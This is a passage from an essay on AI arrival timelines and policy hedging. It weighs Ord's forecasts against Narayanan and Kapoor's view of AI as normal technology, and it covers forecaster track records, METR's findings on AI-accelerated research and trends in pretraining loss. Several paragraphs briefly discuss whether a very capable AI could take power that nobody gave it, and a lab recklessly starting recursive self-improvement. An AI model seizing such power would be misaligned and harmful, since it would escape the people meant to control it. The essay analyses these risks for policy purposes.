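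In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied for the funding platform Manifund. By her account, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggested 30–50%, because most donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, so their wealth will multiply too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, it might be 1% of a $1 trillion total. With logarithmic returns, the $10 billion would do about a seventieth as much good as the $1 billion.

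Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quoted under the reply. He thinks that by the time the saved money is available, people will either have already lost or be winning, in which case they will have plenty of funding and the best opportunities will be gone. Carol N traced the disagreement to the question of how much the future could vary in value if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks it could vary enormously, so he can accept doing less about survival now to have more influence over what follows. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less reason to wait.

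## The case against planning around an arrival date

Ord, Greenblatt and MacAskill disagree about which arrival dates deserve the most effort, but each starts from a range of dates and asks how to divide the work among them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think planners should not start from dates at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that governments should make society better at absorbing shocks of any kind. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan has compared the scale of AI's effects to that of the Industrial Revolution.

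### No day on which AI arrives

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of AI methods from their use. A laboratory may invent a better language model in a few months, but somebody then has to build products with it, and firms have to adopt them. The firms must also reorganise their work, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they gain much. Faster invention does little to speed up these steps.

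Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

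Narayanan and Kapoor applied this argument to dates a month later, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. The Manhattan Project had a sensible goal in building a nuclear weapon, because an explosion would prove that it had succeeded and the effects would be immediate. They think AGI would have neither a clear proof of success nor immediate effects. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, ministers would have no reason to change their plans, since any effect on the economy would still depend on years of work by other people. Historians might eventually agree on a date, but that would not help planners.

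Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have given more weight to a possible exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, which will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. The exception weakens their case against planning around dates, because anyone who thinks a break might happen has to ask, as Ord does, how likely it is and how soon it could come.

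### How much protection slow diffusion gives

In the spring of 2026, the American economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. That May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who favours much stronger controls on AI than they do but agreed with them about jobs. Growth was still about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

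But these figures are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will come early. Ord gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, so he would also have expected a fairly ordinary economy in 2026. Someone who expected it to arrive in 2030 might have expected the same, if she thought the economic effects would come suddenly, close to that date.

Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against some of the dangers people are preparing for. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for customers either, because it already has the computers and expert staff and can change its working methods without a regulator's approval. Ord's bet about very early arrival was that a laboratory would recklessly start recursive self-improvement, which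 slow adoption by other firms would not prevent.

Laboratories may also face delays. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. In November, however, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after reading METR's report on research at Anthropic.

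Ord expects a lag between high intelligence and competence at senior jobs. He told 80,000 Hours that a new superintelligence might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate. It would be the best candidate for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple, because it wouldn't know the company's culture or have the trust of its people. Some experience also takes calendar time, since running more copies can't speed up a business cycle. Ord guessed that the lag could last from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

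This lag could make his forecast misleading in a way that neither side has stressed. Ord's date is when AI both can take over and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. If slow diffusion delayed the doubling by ten years, AI might already have been capable of taking over for most of that decade before it counted as "transformative" by his definition. A safety researcher who treated his median as her deadline would then finish years too late.

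Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI cannot take over until it has power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and that people decide how much power to give it. They expect businesses to demand reliable behaviour in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. The two camps disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI could take power that nobody had given it, and figures on adoption by ordinary firms can't settle that.

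### Policy without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation that Ord's hedge relies on. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar cases, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. People are also unsure whether some policies would help or do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count a forecaster's personal estimate as such a belief.

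Even a correct date might not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned against "the false comfort of prediction" and gave the example of Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what 2026 would look like. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but thought those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. A government that had relied on him would have known roughly what AI could do but prepared for the wrong consequences. This is only one forecast, but it came from someone with an unusually good record.

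Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, which Ord's volcano analogy doesn't capture, is that preparations can interfere with one another. A town can write an evacuation plan and build earthworks without either hindering the other. But if a government restricts powerful AI to a few companies, it may make superintelligence easier to contain while making those companies more dominant and exposing everyone to the same flaws in the same few models. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, spreads power and gives more people the means to defend themselves, but also makes a dangerous system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think compromise between the two views is "unlikely to work".

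Suppose, for illustration, that restricting powerful models would do 10 units of good if transformative AI is less than five years away and 5 units of harm if it isn't, and that releasing them widely would have the opposite effects. A government that puts equal effort into both achieves nothing in either case. At Ord's odds of 1 in 5, restriction has an expected value of −2 and wide release has an expected value of +2, so the government should choose wide release. It should choose restriction only if the chance of arrival within five years is above 1 in 3. When measures conflict, someone who accepts Ord's probability may therefore have good reason not to prepare for early arrival.

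What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They divide resilience measures into four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building up the means to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, and technical expertise in government;
- preparing defences against known threats, with early warning systems, reporting of AI accidents and protection for whistleblowers;
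- spreading AI and the power to regulate it, for instance through open models and several competing regulators.

They call the first three "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. They admit that the last could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

Governments that focus on resilience still have to think about timing. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and no government can strengthen all of them at once. An official choosing between software she could install this year and a training scheme that would take eight years has to make some assumption about how long she has. If she refuses to consider dates, she will probably assume there is time for both.

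### Is early arrival too remote to count?

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5. Preparing for extreme events is often criticized for basing policy on remote possibilities, but few people would call a 1 in 5 chance remote for anything else a government has to plan for. That estimate is also consistent with the view that AI will probably diffuse slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were describing what they saw as the median outcome and had not tried to put numbers on the alternatives. Ord's case for hedging is about the outcomes their essay leaves out.

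AI could arrive early without causing a disaster. If early arrival had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, Ord's figures would imply a 2% chance of disaster from AI arriving within five years. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about the same chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor use YR4 as an example of a "speculative" risk, one that may turn out to be zero once people learn more, and they put catastrophic misalignment in the same class. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid until they could settle the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar for AI.

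The comparison favours Ord in one respect, because he is uncertain about almost everything, not just measurements as the astronomers were. A planner who distrusts his number should change it, but she still has to choose a replacement. In the earlier worked example, with logarithmic returns, a planner who halved Ord's figure to 10% would still give early arrival 22 of her 100 units. At 5% she would give it only 1. She would therefore still hedge if she were fairly sceptical of Ord's figure, but not if she cut it by a factor of ten or a hundred, which is how much Narayanan and Kapoor find that estimates of AI risk differ.

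### Rules written too soon

If governments prepare for early arrival and AI comes late, some of their preparations will have done harm. For example, they might have written rules for the wrong technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rules create categories, which can freeze an industry in its current form. A law may label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", although a program that reads scanned forms is very different from one that rejects applicants. It may put duties on the company that trains a model when only the firm using it knows what it is for. If the law covers only full automation and human approval of every decision, nobody has much reason to develop better kinds of oversight in between.

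Bad rules can also deprive people of benefits that nobody foresaw. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

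The history also supports some early regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators were slow to act on social media, and they don't present their examples of clumsy rules as arguments against regulating. A 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in drone use. A legislature worried about fixing the wrong categories in law could give a rule an expiry date, or require companies to report what they are doing before it sets rules for their conduct. Much of what Ord recommends, such as writing emergency plans or beginning talks on a treaty, doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI in the meantime.

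### Warnings with a year attached

Naming a date can also damage the credibility of the people who gave the warning. In replies to Ord's essay, one reader asked why *AI 2027* had that title, when by the time it appeared Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and another co-author's was 2031. The reader argued that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the general public, and that if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will decide that the "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. The reader thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept it relevant for longer.

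A co-author of the scenario replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, and the other authors still found 2027 plausible. The co-author argued that a scenario can fairly use the most likely year, as long as that year isn't far out in either tail of the forecast and the writers are open about their choice. The co-author conceded that pushing for a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable.

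Another commenter defended the title by comparing it to planning a project. A person may expect a job to take six months even though the steps she can list add up to four, because she allows two months for delays she can't yet name. A detailed story can't easily include an unspecified delay, so it can also come out too short. The commenter added that one could also think it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50% likely by then.

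Both sides have a point, but the title's defenders were mainly answering a charge of dishonesty, while the reader was worried about the title's effect on its audience. Transparency doesn't help much with people who only hear the title. Anyone who shares Ord's forecast and warns of transformative AI "by 2031" should expect an 80% chance of looking wrong.

So far, however, the public doesn't seem to have stopped listening to repeated warnings. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, reckons that safety fears have dominated public discussion of AI at least once a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. They did so again in September 2026, after a security incident and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha considers such fears misguided, which makes this account of their persistence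 more convincing. Coxon's warning also has a deadline, however, and the public's patience may be tested more severely if 2030 passes without a catastrophe.

Ord's suggested wording, that arrival can't be ruled out before 2030 and is likely before 2040, avoids most of this danger. But nothing that happens before 2030 can prove the first half wrong, a weakness Ord criticised in other people's forecasts, and a minister who notices this may disregard the forecast. The second half can be proved wrong, but not until 2040.

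### Fear and the race

Talk of early arrival may also push governments and companies to build AI faster. President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", which Sinha cites as the bluntest kind of race talk. A leader who believes this and hears that superintelligence could be three years away may well spend more to build it first.

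Narayanan and Kapoor think a country would gain little by building AGI first. In the AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies, so no country can keep its methods secret for long. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in May 2025. If countries take decades to put AI to use, a lead of months is worth little, and the advantage goes to the country that uses AI best. They call a "Manhattan Project for AGI" misguided for this reason.

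Their argument is less reassuring about weapons, because they leave military AI out of their analysis and a state could gain from a military system before the rest of its economy adopts AI. They had seen no rush among governments to deploy AI carelessly at home, but that observation dates from early 2025.

Someone who thinks AI may come soon doesn't have to favour racing. To favour it, they would also have to believe that the winner could control what it had built and that its rivals would let it finish, and Ord disputes both. Race talk doesn't need an early date either, as the line from Trump's speech shows by not giving one. Even so, Ord has less of an answer to this objection than to the other two. He can word a forecast carefully and recommend flexible rules, but he can't make a government that accepts his warning follow his advice. A race would also do the most harm if AI did come soon,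 because it would leave even less time to prepare.

### Sorting measures by what they cost if AI comes late

These objections matter more for some measures than for others. At Ord's odds of 1 in 5 that AI comes early, a measure that does 1 unit of harm if AI comes late has to do more than 4 units of good if it comes early. A measure that lasts longer may have to do more good. Suppose a rule does society 1 unit of harm for every year it is in force. If the government will drop it after five years without transformative AI, the rule has to do more than 20 units of net good in the early case. If nobody can repeal it for 30 years, it has to do more than 120.

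| Cost if AI comes late | Examples | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Low, because the measure is useful anyway | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI experts in government, better security for hospitals and power grids | Hardly any |
| High, but reversible | Compulsory testing before release, licences that expire, temporary limits on new models | Rules written too soon; lost credibility, if campaigners promised a date |
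| High and hard to reverse | Permanent state control over which models and research people may publish, a single national AI project | Rules written too soon; concentrated power; for a national project, a faster race |

Both camps support most of the measures in the first row. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written jointly by members of the two groups, reported that their near-term policy priorities largely agree. Ord's hedge could start with these measures without settling the argument about dates. "Low" refers to regret, not price. Better security for every hospital would be expensive, but hospitals face cyberattacks no matter when transformative AI arrives. Greenblatt's view that early work usually stays useful is also easiest to believe for measures like these.

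Agreement hasn't produced much action. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the American federal government had done nothing concrete even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides want. They blame the number of bodies that can block a decision, and suspect that this makes drastic measures tempting, because a president acting alone can order them. This is also a problem for their own proposal, because resilience needs many agencies and local bodies to act. If transformative AI comes within three years, much of that work may not be finished.

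Ord and his critics have the most to argue about in the second row. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. They are more suspicious of measures closer to what they call "extraordinary" intervention, which means acting before there is evidence of harm, restricting people who didn't cause it, or bypassing the normal process of government.

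A government may be able to cancel a measure but not undo its effects. The United States could lift its export controls on chips tomorrow, but if Ord is right that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, that industry would remain. Ord's moratorium is similarly hard to classify as reversible or irreversible, because people could lift it whenever they chose, but he hopes it would last. If superintelligence would have been safe, that durability would be the moratorium's main drawback.

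Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are most persuasive against the measures in the third row. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions. It might begin by licensing a few companies and end by deciding what researchers may publish. If it relied on those controls and neglected other defences, one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat the policy. A 1 in 5 chance of early arrival doesn't justify such restrictions without good evidence that they would work.

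But some decisions in the other direction are just as hard to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models while staying ready to change course, but a government that changed course could restrict only unreleased models, even if one already released turned out to be dangerous. The test that counts against permanent controls therefore applies to open release too, except that the harm comes if transformative AI arrives early rather than late. The case for releasing each new model also weakens as its capabilities grow.

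## How wide the uncertainty should be after 2026

Ord's advice to hedge depends on a forecast that gives substantial probability to both early and late arrival. Governments and funders would have good reason to bet on early arrival if transformative AI were almost certain to come within five years, and they could leave the emergency plans for later if it were almost certain to take at least fifteen. Since Ord defended his forecast in July, AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and METR has published evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Anyone who uses Ord's numbers in December has to decide how much this evidence should change them.

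### Averaging experts who disagree

Ord thinks forecasts should be wide because experts have disagreed for years and most are very unsure of their own answers.

Suppose a planner asks three experts for the chance of transformative AI within five years, and they answer 50%, 15% and 5%. If she has no reason to trust one more than another, she can average the answers and get 23%. If she gives the expert who said 50% only a tenth of the weight and divides the rest equally, she gets 14%. If she ignores that expert, she still gets 10%. To reach 5%, she would have to be sure that the two experts who gave higher answers were wrong. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with equal weights, a common alternative, gives 17%.

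Averaging probabilities keeps every date that any expert takes seriously, whereas the mayor mistakenly averaged the experts' dates and planned for a year that none of them had named. Ord suggests that a planner could reasonably average the probabilities from three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a good deal.

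Averaging experts' forecasts can mislead a planner if the experts have been listening to each other, because the same opinion is then counted several times. Greenblatt therefore usually states his view before deferring to anyone, though he doubts that deferring would make his dates much later.

Equal weights are also hard to justify once the experts have track records. Ord assumes that each side in a disagreement has the clearer view about half the time. That is reasonable when a planner knows nothing about either expert, but a planner who knows how accurate each expert's past forecasts were can give more weight to the better forecaster.

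### What the forecasters say

Kokotajlo is the best test of Ord's claim that individual forecasts are wide, because he is known for early dates and publishes his whole distribution. These are his forecasts and those of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project during 2026:

| Forecast | What it is about | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as of March | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mode 2028, median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
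| Kokotajlo, April | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in July | Not stated, probably the same as in March | Median 4 years away, 80% interval from 9 months to 14 years |
| A colleague, August | The same as in April | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

In his March forecast, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by his most likely year. Ord split the forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On these figures, a government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

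The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029. By July, according to Ord, Kokotajlo had also changed his broader forecast. The median was still about four years away, but the date after which he saw only a 10% chance of arrival had moved from beyond 2050 to 2040. Almost all of the change was at the late end. The interval shrank by nearly half in years, but its late end was still about 19 times as far away as its early end, down from about 25 times.

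Older forecasts are useful mainly as history. Epoch AI, a research group, compared leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The predicted wait was about 30% shorter in the second survey. As Ord recalled to 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast in one of the surveys gave a 10% chance that this would happen within four years and a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. On Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period. Anyone who had planned around the average at the start of that period would have had to revise their plans several times.

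Experts still disagreed in 2026. Jurkovic's median of early 2028 is for superintelligence and Erdil's of 2040 is for full automation, but definitions are unlikely to account for all of a 12-year gap. (Erdil's median had been 2045 when Ord quoted it in March, so he has moved earlier too.)

### Whether the late dates mean anything

Wiblin was nervous about relying on the width of these forecasts. He suspected that the AI Futures Project had modelled fast scenarios in detail and then added a chance that everything would take much longer, without thinking hard about how. If so, the late part of the curve contains little information.

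He seems to be partly right. In the AI Futures Project's August update, one of its forecasters got a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 from the group's model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". But such allowances can be worth making. An earlier version of the model had put a similar milestone in December 2028, but Eli Lifland, who leads the forecasting with Kokotajlo, distrusted the model and chose 2030. He now thinks 2030 was the better answer.

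Another reason to expect a long tail is that computing power and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, as a member of the AI Futures Project explained to a reader. If transformative AI has not arrived by the time growth slows, each further step will take longer.

A more serious problem is that many people forecast when AI *could* arrive, and others read them as saying when it *will*. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Some of its forecasters had assumed that nobody would slow AI down, although the group's documents implied otherwise. All its forecasts will now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

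A government forecasting when AI will arrive has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Ord thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a moratorium or treaty keeps transformative AI from arriving by 2040. Suppose Kokotajlo's July forecast ignores that possibility and gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040. Multiplying by the 90% chance that no such agreement holds gives 81%. The chance of arrival after 2040 nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, even though the technology is no harder to build.

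### Why Ord expects slower progress

Besides appealing to disagreement, Ord gave 80,000 Hours his own reasons for thinking that AGI could take until 2040 or longer.

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't produce an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. AI can already write code and run simple experiments, but researchers also have to decide what is worth trying when nobody knows which change would help. Ord said that even instantaneous programming might not bring forward the arrival of transformative AI by much. Improvement could also level off as systems become more complex, even if AI could do everything human researchers do.

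Another reason for wide uncertainty is that nobody knows how much is left to do. AI researchers have repeatedly built a test, watched AI go from a few percent to nearly full marks, and then found that important abilities were still missing. Ord used to feel that there was perhaps one more test to go, and now wonders whether there could be ten. METR's "time horizon" has the same problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The trend has been remarkably steady, but no one knows whether AI becomes transformative at a time horizon of a day, a month or ten years, so even a perfect forecast of the trend wouldn't give a date.

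The reasoning models that drove recent progress also learned mainly from tasks with answers a computer can check. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that work. It might have to bankrupt 100,000 cafés to learn to run one in the same way.

Finally, Ord expects the inputs to AI to grow more slowly from around 2030. Companies have gained computing power partly by spending far more money and taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones, and they can't keep doing either indefinitely. They have also already trained on most of what people have written. Wiblin found it hard to believe that transformative AI would arrive after 2040, because even a conservative projection gives companies 10,000 times as much computing power by then. Ord disagreed because, if that much growth before the mid-2030s hasn't been enough, he would take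 it as a sign that something other than scale is missing.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much data has mattered by training small models with different combinations of training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. This gives Ord's worry about data more weight, since a shortage would affect the larger source of past gains. But the gains from data came partly from choosing and filtering text more carefully, which companies can keep doing after they run out of new books.

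### How forecasters have done

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026, he scored about 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

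His own misses were large. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which many people thought absurdly fast, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

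Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026, but earlier records are less one-sided. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey by Grace, in which 352 experts predicted 32 milestones, and judged the overall result "just right".

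A planner can use these records to change the weights in her average. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2025 her three experts had been asked how likely it was that progress in 2026 would be as fast as it turned out to be. The expert who gives early arrival 50% had said 60%, the one who gives it 15% had said 20%, and the one who gives it 5% had said 5%. Since the experts started with equal weights, Bayes' rule makes each expert's new weight proportional to the probability they gave to what happened. The weights become 71%, 24% and 6%, and the chance of arrival within five years rises from 23% to 39%.

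High test scores count against only those experts who doubted early arrival because they expected AI to improve slowly. They don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to improve rapidly but affect society slowly. Todd, like most forecasters, had predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on economic growth or employment, and so far it hasn't. Ord's definition of transformative AI requires science and technology to be advancing twice as fast, which nobody can infer from a test score.

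The size of the errors matters as well as their direction. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that any answer would fall outside at least half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question. A forecaster who learns that AI is progressing faster than she predicted should move her dates earlier, but if the outcome fell well outside her range, she should probably widen the range too.

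### The autumn's proofs

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

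Ord had been more careful than most of those researchers. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in July, AI had recently disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed, but said that proving things is only part of mathematics. He imagined a machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond. If it worked through all possible statements one by one, the stars would burn out before it reached Erdős's conjecture, so somebody would still have to choose the interesting questions. Somebody would also have to invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, before anyone could state the questions in them. Ord had seen no evidence that AI could do this, though he accepted it might be only a year away.

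The autumn's results don't refute him, because people had chosen Navier–Stokes and the other famous problems long before AI worked on them, and he had already granted for the sake of argument that AI could prove theorems perfectly. Checkable answers also help most in mathematics, so success there is weak evidence about whether AI can run a café or a ministry.

But the results weaken his case for a long wait. In July he described AI as starting to prove "nontrivial theorems" and wondered how many further stages there might be. That stage took a few months. If choosing questions and founding theories are similar stages, they may not take long either. They also overlap with proving, since mathematicians have often had to invent new ideas to prove old conjectures.

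A forecaster at the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is testing "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which AI research experiments are worth running. The model Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans. This bears directly on Ord's main reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, but the tasks again had answers that a computer could check, and Ord's doubt is greatest about the kind of insight that nobody knows how to test.

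### Is AI research speeding up?

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate when coding will be automated from how quickly AI is speeding it up. The estimate was based on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guess in August was an uplift of 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected that gain to double every five months and thought automated coding would correspond to an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028.

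The date depends much more on whether the gain keeps doubling at the same rate than on where it starts. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift of 1.04, a gain of 0.04, takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months, and delays the result only until the spring of 2030. If the doubling time were a year, even his median starting point would put the result in late 2030.

The group got similar dates from two other methods, extending the time-horizon trend and extending the revenue of AI companies, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. Only a slight increase in confidence seems reasonable, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods, though they said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

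In November, METR, an outside group, published better evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after studying the company for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

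Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report to mean that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and kept to the new pace. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, for the same reason, Anthropic's acceleration may have come from a new training method that it adopted later than OpenAI, with little contribution from AI systems doing research. METR itself thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

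The two explanations for the speedup imply different rates of future progress. If AI caused most of it, better AI should speed up research further. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, progress may stay at the new rate. Even then, transformative AI would arrive sooner, because the same progress takes half as long at twice the old pace.

Davidson made a strong update towards earlier automation of AI research, but only a moderate one towards an explosion in AI progress afterwards. The report convinced him that better models supply much more research labour than he had thought. It gave him less evidence about whether extra labour is enough, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments. He concluded that accelerating progress "could still go either way".

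### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Later in November OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to encourage shared safety standards, even though they would help competitors.

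*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic view of scaling Ord gave in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that companies needed a million times as much computing power to halve a model's remaining error. Under such a rule, making loss fall seven times as fast requires raising the yearly growth factor in computing power to the seventh power. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, for instance, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. Nobody has that much hardware, so most of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as better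 methods or data.

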